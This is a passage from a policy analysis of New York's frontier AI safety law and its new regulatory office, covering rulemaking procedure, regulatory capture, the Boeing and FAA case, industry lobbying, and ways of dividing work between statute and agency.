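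DIGIT's early consultation would look much like these workshops, and perhaps ten large developers could each expect a meeting. But in New York a formal comment period would follow, and DIGIT would have to answer the comments publicly. The European chairs had no comparable duty, though they described their main changes as they made them. DIGIT could copy their practice of publishing several drafts, which let people see changes like the one on discrimination in time to object.

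### What a legislature has to explain

If New York put the standards in a statute, nobody would have to publish an answer to objections. A committee can hold a hearing on a bill but usually doesn't have to. New Yorkers can register support or opposition on the State Senate's page for the minimum-standards bill, which passes their view on to their senator, who can ignore it.

The most important negotiations may happen after both houses have voted. A New York governor often agrees to sign a bill only if legislators promise to change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on this condition. The public had about two months to read the amendment before the Assembly passed it, but Hochul and legislators had already agreed on the changes in private.

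Hochul had objected that the original lacked specificity, but she did not have to explain why the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models should be removed, or respond to anyone who wanted to keep it. If DIGIT had proposed a similar ban and then dropped it, SAPA would have required a new notice, another comment period and a published account of the change.

Legislators answer to the public in another way, since they vote on the record and voters can remove them. This is an advantage for questions such as how much risk of mass death is acceptable, but it is less useful for questions such as how many hours of testing to require, which few people will remember at the next election. Legislators who delegate can still take part. SAPA requires an agency to send each proposal to legislative leaders and to a commission that reviews regulations, and their comments would go into the public assessment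 along with everyone else's.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

A published answer is useful only if other people can test it. Much of the best evidence about AI safety belongs to developers, who may have good reasons to keep it secret. For example, a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone else do the same.

Suppose DIGIT proposes 500 hours of outside testing for each new model. A developer replies that in its own trials, experts found 95% of the serious weaknesses within 100 hours, and it offers the results in confidence. DIGIT is persuaded and cuts the requirement to 100 hours. In its published assessment, DIGIT can say that it received this evidence and believed it. But because the results are confidential, a university researcher can't check how skilled the experts were, whether the worst weaknesses were among the 5% they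 missed, or whether the developer ran other trials with less favorable results.

When an agency proposes a rule, SAPA requires it to name an official from whom the public can get any scientific study that "served as the basis for the rule and any supporting data". The agency does not have to do this in the notice for a revised rule, so evidence that arrives in the comment period and leads DIGIT to weaken its proposal might never become public.

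The problem also arises when secret evidence supports a stricter rule. Incident reports and developers' quarterly summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. It isn't clear whether SAPA would require DIGIT to hand over an incident report that it used as the basis for a new standard, or whether the exemption would prevail. DIGIT's annual report must include anonymized information about incidents, but with so few large developers, competitors might easily guess which company was involved.

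DIGIT could ask independent experts to examine confidential data and publish an opinion on whether it supports the developer's claim. The research center at Binghamton might be able to do this if DIGIT and the developer agreed to give it access. DIGIT could also give developers a reason to allow outside review by announcing in advance that it will not weaken a proposed standard based on results that nobody outside the company has checked.

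## Could the industry capture the regulator, and is a legislature safer?

DIGIT could follow every rule on consultation and still come to see AI safety mostly as developers see it. Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Keeping the standards in the legislature's hands might not avoid this danger, because much of the evidence behind the best-known theory of capture came from legislatures.

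In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. An industry wants things that only a government can provide, above all a way to keep out new competitors. Politicians want votes and money, which an industry can help supply. Voters might object if they knew what each favor cost them, but it usually costs each person too little to be worth finding out.

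One of Stigler's main examples was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, and he found stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Limits were looser where many farmers owned trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railroad stations could carry only half as much as a truck that served one. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss point out that legislatures, rather than agencies, passed most of the truck limits and occupational licensing laws that Stigler studied.

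### Suspecting capture and showing it

Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained from it. Those gains are weak evidence of purpose, because nearly every rule helps somebody. A rule requiring outside tests of AI models would benefit companies that sell tests, even if they had no part in creating the rule.

Carpenter and Moss ask for more. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should:

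1. say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that other people could show the claim to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Suppose again that DIGIT cuts its proposed 500 hours of outside testing to 100 after developers object. If the developers were right that the extra 400 hours would find almost nothing, DIGIT has learned something, but the cut looks much more like capture if they were wrong and knew it. An outsider who sees only the two numbers can't tell which happened.

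According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no case passes this test without controversy. The closest they found was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes. Stigler noted that it had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The test is therefore better for judging accusations of capture than for designing an office. Legislators can take easy precautions without proof that capture will happen.

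Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or to replace both it and the agency. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules loosened or left unenforced. This is a more likely danger for a safety standard than the one Stigler mostly worried about, in which an industry wants more regulation.

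The best early evidence on capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024. Most did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. There was also little AI regulation to capture at the time.

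In 2024, only four of the experts named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence, but by June 2026 AI-related political groups had spent more than $50 million on that year's elections (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles and urged the public to treat the problem as an emergency. However, they counted arguments and tactics that could lead to capture, and they say their study does not measure how much capture has occurred. Few of these instances would pass Carpenter and Moss's test on the evidence of a news article alone.

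### Information that only developers have

DIGIT's reliance on developers for information is probably its most serious route to capture. Fifteen of the 17 experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they measure them. Nine mentioned companies withholding information or releasing only the favorable parts.

A developer could do this without lying. It might persuade DIGIT to judge the danger of biological weapons only by what a novice can do with a model's help. DIGIT could then enforce its standard strictly for years and never ask how much the model helps someone with a biology degree. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that arguing with AI companies over technical details was like arguing with the military about strategy when only the military can produce the statistics.

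DIGIT can't write good rules without developers' help, but developers don't always agree with one another. Anthropic has supported several state AI laws, while OpenAI's president and investors in the company have funded opposition to them, so DIGIT could ask one company's engineers to criticize another's claims. This would work less well where developers share an interest, as they might in limiting outsiders' access to unreleased models.

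### Fees and jobs

DIGIT's budget will come from perhaps ten companies, and it might go easy on them as a result. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, is a bad precedent. A bank that disliked the office could switch to a different regulator and take its fees along. Carpenter and Moss describe how the office issued rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that freed these banks from state mortgage laws. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

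New York's charge should be much safer, because developers can't choose another regulator or refuse to pay. If eight developers equally shared a budget of $5.2 million and one left the state, the other seven would each pay about $743,000 instead of $650,000, and DIGIT would lose no funding. But legislators have to approve DIGIT's spending, and developers could still complain to them that the office was too big.

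Jobs are a more realistic worry, because an official who hopes to work for a developer may not want to annoy it. Benjamin Lawsky, the superintendent who created the BitLicense, left DFS in June 2015, the month it issued the final rule, and started a consulting firm. In 2017 he joined the board of the virtual currency company Ripple, whose subsidiary had received one of the first BitLicenses. Critics found it distasteful that he could write a complicated rule and then sell advice to companies in the same field. But this is weak evidence of capture, because DFS licensed Ripple's subsidiary a year after Lawsky had left, and most of the industry thought his rule was too strict.

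Research on the revolving door between government and industry is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill. DIGIT's staff might behave in either way, since a technical employee may impress a developer by finding a flaw in its tests or by being easy to work with.

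The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door already mattered in AI policy. Several of their examples came from politics rather than regulatory agencies. A top aide to Senate leader Chuck Schumer had gone to work for Microsoft, and a former French minister, Cédric O, had co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have helped it. One expert predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by the industry.

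### Pressure through the governor

A developer that can't persuade DIGIT might persuade the governor. DIGIT reports to the superintendent of DFS, whom the governor appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss. The governor could delay a rule for months without giving a public reason, and DIGIT's technical staff could do little about it.

Governor Hochul insisted on narrowing the RAISE Act in 2025, but by September 2026 she was talking about strengthening it, which Edwards called "a significant about-face". An office that answers to an elected governor can respond to public alarm more quickly than an independent one, but a rule that depends on the governor's current view of AI could weaken again just as quickly.

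### Rules that only large companies can meet

Stigler would have expected the largest developers to ask for strict standards to keep smaller competitors out. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, argues that even useful safety rules can have this effect. The cost of proving that a drug works is easier for large companies to afford than for small ones, and many smaller banks disappeared after Dodd-Frank made banking rules more expensive to follow.

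In New York, the effect would fall on companies that had just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company at the threshold but only 0.02% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

Only three of the interviews touched on using AI policy to limit competition, and one expert thought the worry made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. It sees a greater risk that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, might try to use an AI regulator to protect their jobs. DIGIT would be less useful to them because it would regulate only catastrophic risk.

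Still, a single clause could exclude a whole type of competitor. If DIGIT required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, no company that let people download its models could comply, and the rule would leave the market to companies that keep theirs private. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but DIGIT should be suspicious if only the companies that would gain are asking for it, even if those companies have a reputation for caring about safety.

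### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The best-documented recent case of a regulator relying too heavily on a company is probably that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing. The FAA must certify that new aircraft are safe, but it doesn't have enough specialists to check everything itself. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, it let Boeing choose some of its own employees to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. They assessed designs and test results while Boeing paid their salaries.

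Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

An 18-month House Transportation Committee investigation of the 737 MAX found that a Boeing test pilot needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four. Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In 2016, a Boeing employee who worked on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reported. The investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest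 of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. The inspector general's report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* expressed doubt that the FAA's oversight could identify future dangers at Boeing, even after some improvements. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the plane fly again.

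Some of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Everyone agrees that the public interest required a plane that didn't crash, and managers who overrule their experts at a company's request are moving policy towards that company's interests. But the best-known decisions of that kind concerned the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on another Boeing plane, neither of which caused the crashes. With MCAS, the larger problems were that Boeing concealed information and the FAA didn't understand the information it had. Both can happen without the regulator wanting to please the industry. Good Morning America reported that Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, admitted there was room for improvement but denied that the certification system was broken.

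In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each company employee who does certification work on its behalf and penalizes company managers who interfere with that work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates decisions on critical design features, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA still could not do all the work itself.

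Congress had also weakened the FAA's oversight. In October 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash, a new statute required the FAA to delegate certification tasks more fully to approved companies unless it found a reason not to. The statute could not have caused the MAX's flaws, since the FAA had certified the plane in 2017, but it shows that a legislature can respond to an industry's complaints about a slow regulator by weakening the regulator.

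New York relies on companies even more than the FAA did, since DIGIT does not approve models. The public at least has no official approval to trust too much, though that could change if companies began to advertise that their frameworks met New York's minimum standards.

### How the RAISE Act lost its ban

The legislature should face the same test as an agency, and the rewriting of the RAISE Act is the obvious case.

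| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Law since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developer describes its own |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
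| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Dedicated state office | None | DIGIT, with rulemaking power and charges on developers |

Governor Hochul wanted a more specific law that matched California's, and her first counterproposal reportedly replaced most of the bill with California's text. The sponsors, Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also presented the new office as one of the law's advantages over California's. The final law dropped New York's strongest safety rule, but it created an agency that might later write another.

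In its December announcement, the New York State Senate said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had "spent millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. It did not name them or break down the figure, and the bill's sponsors had an interest in making their opponents sound powerful. The bill's public opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities.

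This evidence meets at most part of Carpenter and Moss's test. If a ban on unreasonably dangerous models was in the public interest, then the policy clearly moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. The industry also clearly meant to bring this about. It is harder to show that its lobbying caused the change, because Hochul had other reasons for narrowing the bill and might have asked for much the same rewrite if nobody had lobbied her. "Unreasonable" was vague, companies would have had to follow different rules in New York and California, and President Trump had ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws eight days before she signed the bill.

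Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, since voters can approve or punish it. That is a fair point in general, but it is weaker here because the important bargaining was private and few voters could have known there had been a ban to lose.

Capture is plausible but unproven, as it is at most agencies. The industry got much of what it wanted from the elected branches before DIGIT had any full-time staff to influence.

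### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores then ran for Congress in a Manhattan district, and the industry tried to make an example of him. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that favors lighter regulation, spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. The group told the Associated Press that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

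Groups that favor stronger safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to support him, according to Rogelberg. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* noted that the race was the second most expensive House primary on record.

Bores lost in June 2026 by 39% to 35%, but Leading the Future doesn't deserve all the credit. The AI money on his side was more than double the AI money against him. The winner, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher also promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, so the industry did not get a friendlier member of Congress.

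The campaign may have been aimed partly at other politicians. Bores warned that the spending would deter lawmakers from regulating AI, though nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that groups like these are partly sending a signal. A state legislator who has never had a well-funded opponent might notice that one AI bill attracted $8 million in attack ads. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI groups had backed lost in November, which probably weakened the signal.

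Anthropic's side of the spending deserves the same suspicion. A company that already tests its models heavily may sincerely want strict rules, but it would also benefit if its competitors had to pay for similar tests. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason.

### Is the legislature safer?

The main advantage of a statute is that the industry can't weaken it quietly. An agency can weaken a standard by interpreting it generously, putting off an update or never checking whether companies comply. To weaken a standard in a statute, the industry has to win a new vote in both houses. But the need for a new vote also protects concessions that the industry won at the start. If lobbyists get a bad danger threshold into the Act, DIGIT can't remove it.

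Legislators are more exposed to political money than DIGIT's deputy director, who can't be targeted with $8 million of election advertisements. They also have the same problem with information as DIGIT, and usually less time to deal with it. Bores is unusual in having been a computer engineer before he entered politics, and he will leave the Assembly at the end of 2026 because he ran for Congress instead of seeking re-election.

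Public attention is the best protection against capture for both agencies and legislatures, because it makes favoring the industry politically risky. In a Blue Rose Research poll earlier in 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other. Attention will probably protect a legislature least on the details of a testing standard, because hardly anyone except the companies follows them.

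The danger of capture is a good reason to build protections into any bill that gives DIGIT more power, but on balance it doesn't seem to justify preferring the legislature.

### Which safeguards would help?

**Published reasons.** DIGIT would already have to explain in public why it rejected significant alternatives. This does little about pressure from the governor, because DIGIT could present a change the governor wanted as its own idea. A 1993 executive order partly addresses this problem for federal agencies. They must identify the changes they made to a major rule at the request of the White House office that reviews it, and that office must disclose its meetings with outsiders about the rule. The minimum-standards bill could impose similar duties on DIGIT and the governor's staff. New York's public database, Project Sunlight, already records many meetings between state officials and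 outside representatives, but not what anyone asked for.

**Cooling-off periods.** New York law bars state employees, for two years after they leave, from appearing before their old agency or taking pay for work on matters before it. They can never work on a case or application that they personally handled for the state. These rules would stop a DIGIT employee from leaving to argue a developer's case before DIGIT, but not from taking a research job at the same company.

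Legislators could ban such jobs for a year or two, but this might make it even harder for DIGIT to hire technical staff or borrow researchers who expect to return to the field. Von Knebel similarly argues that secondments build a regulator's expertise but also create a revolving door. A ban that covered only the director and deputy directors would deter fewer recruits. DIGIT could also require other staff to report job talks with a developer and stop working on matters that affect that developer.

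**Independent technical advice** is the most important protection against relying on developers for information, provided that the advisers really are independent. Ten of the 17 experts worried about industry influence over academics, who often depend on AI companies for funding and computing power. Some universities belong to the AI Alliance, so academia and industry are not always separate groups. DIGIT should ask its advisers to disclose their funding and pay for some of its own research so that developers don't decide which questions get studied.

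An outside body that repeats some of a developer's tests could catch the kind of result that Boeing kept to itself. But a verifier that needs a developer's repeat business is in a similar position to the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA and knew that their careers depended on Boeing. DIGIT could instead assign verifiers to developers and fund them through its existing charge. Verifiers would also need a legal duty to report serious problems directly to DIGIT, because the developer might not pass them on.

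**Legislative review.** The legislature could hold an annual hearing on DIGIT's standards, with DIGIT's technical staff and outside researchers as witnesses. This would be most useful against a gradual weakening of the standards, since legislators could ask why DIGIT had not updated a standard or had never questioned a developer's tests. They could also ask what the standards cost the smallest company covered, which would help reveal rules that only the largest developers can afford. Letting the legislature block DIGIT's rules would be riskier. If either house could stop a rule by itself, a developer that failed to persuade DIGIT would need to persuade only one house.

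## How can statute and regulation share the work?

Every American law or bill on frontier AI divides the work between a legislature and an agency. They differ in which decisions each body makes, who checks the developers, and what happens if the agency never acts. The table shows where they stand as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What the statute fixes | What the agency decides | Who checks compliance | If the agency does nothing |
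|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Which changes to recommend | Attorney general | The duties stay as they are |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Ten framework topics, incident reports | Extra reporting rules | Attorney general | The duties stay as they are |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus yearly audits | Guidance and reporting systems | Outside auditors from 2028, attorney general | Audits go ahead without official guidance |
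| New York's verifier bill, S10373 | Yearly checks by an outside verifier | Who may verify, and what they may see | Outside verifiers, attorney general | Nobody is eligible to verify from 2029 |
| New York's minimum-standards bill, S10456 | A goal and a deadline | The standards | Attorney general | There are no standards |
| RAISE Act 2.0, S10731 | Quarterly reports, frequent risk assessments | Limits on computing power | State-licensed examiners, attorney general | There are no limits on computing power |
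| Three federal proposals | A regulator with power to block models | Which models to block | The regulator | It depends on the bill |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing binding | Auditors the companies hire | Companies keep whatever promises they choose to |

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 puts almost all of developers' duties in the statute. New York's duties look similar because Governor Hochul's rewrite started from California's text, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported.

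California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and advise the legislature whether to change them. If it finds that a model trained with a third of the threshold amount of computing can already help someone make a nerve agent, it can recommend a lower threshold, but the model's developer will have no new duties until both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it. On the other hand, the executive branch can't quietly relax existing duties.

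Illinois went further than California without giving its agency much more power. A legislature can evidently write detailed AI rules in under three weeks when nearly everyone supports them. The Illinois bill had been idle since April 2025, apparently as a placeholder. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), its sponsor filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026, and it had passed both houses by May 29. Nobody in the House voted against it.

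The main addition is a yearly independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must assess the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over unredacted documents but can impose security and confidentiality conditions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

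Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial accounting, where professional bodies have spent decades writing the standards. Nobody has written equivalent standards for AI safety, so the first auditors, whom developers will choose and pay, will largely decide what a good audit involves. The state's emergency management agency can issue guidance, which would help if it came before 2028.

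The audit also inherits the weakness of the frameworks. The company described earlier, which follows a poor framework exactly, would probably pass.

Illinois has a second check that New York's RAISE Act lacks, which is whistleblower provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to employees who raise concerns, and give directors a quarterly summary. An employee may know about a test the company decided not to run, which an auditor could miss because auditors mostly see what the company provides.

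DIGIT could probably benefit from the Illinois audits without a new law. Section 1429 lets it consider additional reporting requirements, and it could use that power to ask each developer for its full audit report. It would first need to settle whether the reports would be confidential, because the public records exemptions in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act do not mention audits.

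### New York's verifier bill

State Senator Gounardes introduced the verifier bill on the same day as the minimum-standards bill. It would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to report on whether the developer had followed its own framework, where the framework was too unclear to check, whether the developer's redactions were legitimate, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk matched the verifier's findings (New York State Senate, 2026). The developer could not make payment depend on the result. An identical bill, A11636, reached the Assembly in July (New York State Assembly, 2026).

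The statute would create the duty to use a verifier, and DIGIT would decide who qualifies. By July 1, 2028, DIGIT would have to adopt rules on accrediting verifiers, how much access they get, and what their reports must contain. It could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a developer for some time after they leave the verifier. Until January 2029, a developer could choose any verifier that had no financial ties to it. After that, it could use only an accredited one.

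If DIGIT has accredited no verifiers by January 2029, every large developer would be required to hire a verifier but unable to do so lawfully. A judge would be unlikely to penalize a company for failing to do the impossible, so the checks would stop, and developers with something to hide would benefit. Legislators could avoid this by letting developers keep using unaccredited verifiers until DIGIT has accredited, say, three.

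The two May bills also don't fit together yet. Under the verifier bill, the verifier would check whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether the framework meets DIGIT's minimum standards. Adding that second check to the verifier's list would fix this. The bills also have a clerical conflict. The verifier bill would renumber DIGIT's existing rulemaking power as section 1430, but the minimum-standards bill gives that number to its own new section.

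### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much more ambitious bill at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop, it would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion developing them over three years. This spending test is aimed at companies such as a start-up that has spent $2 billion on research but sold nothing. The current Act does not count such a company as a "large" developer, however dangerous its model is, because it has no revenue.

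The statute would contain many of the reporting duties. Companies would report every quarter on their computing resources and on how much of their AI research is automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in risk or automation. They would also have to assess their risks every 90 days, BKReader reported. Penalties for a first violation could reach $1 million a day, compared with a current maximum of $1 million in total.

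State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need as much technical background as the companies' researchers, or the companies will be "able to run circles around them". He pointed out that outside researchers who investigated July's attack on Hugging Face had limited access to information and only a few days.

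The largest power the bill delegates to DIGIT is to restrict the computing resources a company uses to train models or automate AI research, when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Such a limit could prevent a model from being trained, while a minimum standard changes what a developer has to do before releasing one. DIGIT does not yet appear to have the staff to decide when such a limit is justified. Much of the training also happens in other states, so a developer could argue more strongly that New York was regulating business outside its borders.

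In New York, the attorney general would have to seek a court order to halt a dangerous activity or restrict a model's deployment. That is slower than an agency order, but the state would have to present its evidence to a judge outside the executive branch.

Like the other two New York bills, this one lapses at the end of 2026 unless it passes first.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

Transformer reported on December 4 that three major proposals in Congress would each create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ most in how much they rely on the regulator to act.

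Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bill on audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The revised version adds the regulator but sets no binding federal safety standards. If the regulator did nothing, companies could presumably release their models as they do now. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so inaction by the regulator would keep such models off the market unless the law treated silence as approval. Companies would complain quickly about the delay, as they did about the BitLicense, and might well press for hasty approvals.

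The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability can work without an agency because an injured person can go to court, but it is much less useful against a disaster too large for the developer to pay for. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

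According to Stan, an earlier Senate draft, from September, would have given AI companies a duty of care. That is another way to put a broad principle in a statute and leave judges to work out what it means.

All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again too.

The White House has meanwhile tried an approach that doesn't rely on a statute. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Amazon and Microsoft, which have signed the European Code, are not among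 the six.

The accord's standards could indirectly gain some legal force in New York. If a company writes in its framework that it will follow them, the attorney general can penalize it for breaking that promise. DIGIT could also copy the standards into its first rule if they turn out to be specific enough to enforce.

### A floor that rules can only raise

In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a law requiring the government to set mandatory standards, with compulsory independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues instead that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". That is a good objection to a statute full of technical detail, but a weaker one to a statute that fixes a few basic duties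 and lets an agency change the rest.

A statute can set a minimum that the agency may raise but not lower. Congress did this for central air conditioners in 1987, when it wrote a minimum efficiency rating of 10 into a statute and let the Department of Energy increase it. The department raised the minimum to 13 in January 2001. Under a new administration it tried to lower it to 12, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) that it could not.

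A floor of this kind protects against an agency quietly weakening a rule, as an industry might want, but it also makes mistakes permanent. An efficiency rating is a single number, and everyone agrees which direction is stricter, but AI tests are harder to rank. Suppose DIGIT requires 500 hours of testing by human experts, and automated testers later find more problems in ten hours. A rule that cut the human hours to 50 and added the automated test might be safer, but a developer's critics could attack it as a reduction. A floor could allow substitutions that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the original, the criterion that the RAISE Act already uses for federal incident-reporting standards.

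The September letter asks for a floor between governments as well, with Congress setting a minimum that states may exceed.

### Defining "unreasonable"

Legislators could let DIGIT set the standards but define more clearly which risks are unreasonable. That definition would also make the delegation easier to defend in court.

Since nobody can measure a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, a statute that defined unreasonable risk numerically would also have to specify how to produce the number. For example, it could call a risk unreasonable if a panel of five independent experts puts it above 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the five estimates are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in a million. The developer would pass if the panel used the median, 1 in 20,000, but fail if it used the average, about 1 in 450. If the statute didn't specify which to use, whoever ran the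 panel would decide whether the developer passed.

A procedural definition of unreasonable risk avoids estimates. The statute could treat a risk as unreasonable if the developer releases a model before outside testers have finished, or without a safeguard that a comparable company already uses successfully and the developer can afford. An investigator could check both conditions, and the second becomes stricter as safeguards improve, without a new rule. However, the definition doesn't limit the total danger. If no company has a safeguard that works, every company could release its model after outside testing without the risk counting as unreasonable.

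### Standards that apply if the agency is late

A deadline works better if something happens when the agency misses it. The best-known example is the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. Congress was frustrated with the Environmental Protection Agency's slow progress on toxic waste, so it scheduled a series of bans, known as "hammers", on putting untreated hazardous waste in or on the land. Each ban would take effect on a fixed date unless the EPA first wrote treatment standards to replace it.

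The hammers seem to have worked. The first ban, on solvents and dioxins, was due to take effect on November 8, 1986, and the EPA published its standards on November 7, though it had met only a small fraction of its other deadlines. For some later groups of waste, Congress chose a milder default that allowed disposal under certain conditions, and the EPA didn't finish the standards for many of those wastes until May 1990, when a full ban was due.

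The EPA probably met its deadlines because the ban changed what industry wanted. A company that expects a costly rule usually gains from delay, but a waste company facing a total ban needed the rule. However, meeting the deadlines required the EPA to concentrate staff on these rules and to postpone some requirements for up to two years where there weren't enough treatment plants.

Congress tried a different default in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990. If the Food and Drug Administration missed its deadline for final rules on food labels, its proposed rules would become final automatically. The agency published final rules in January 1993, about two months late. With this approach, legislators don't have to write a technical default. In New York it would also let DIGIT impose its first draft without answering public comments, so legislators would want to limit how long the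 draft could stay in force.

### Expiry dates and required reviews

An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law. The June House draft, for instance, would have overridden state AI laws for only three years, Roll Call reported. States would then have regained their powers unless Congress voted to extend the override.

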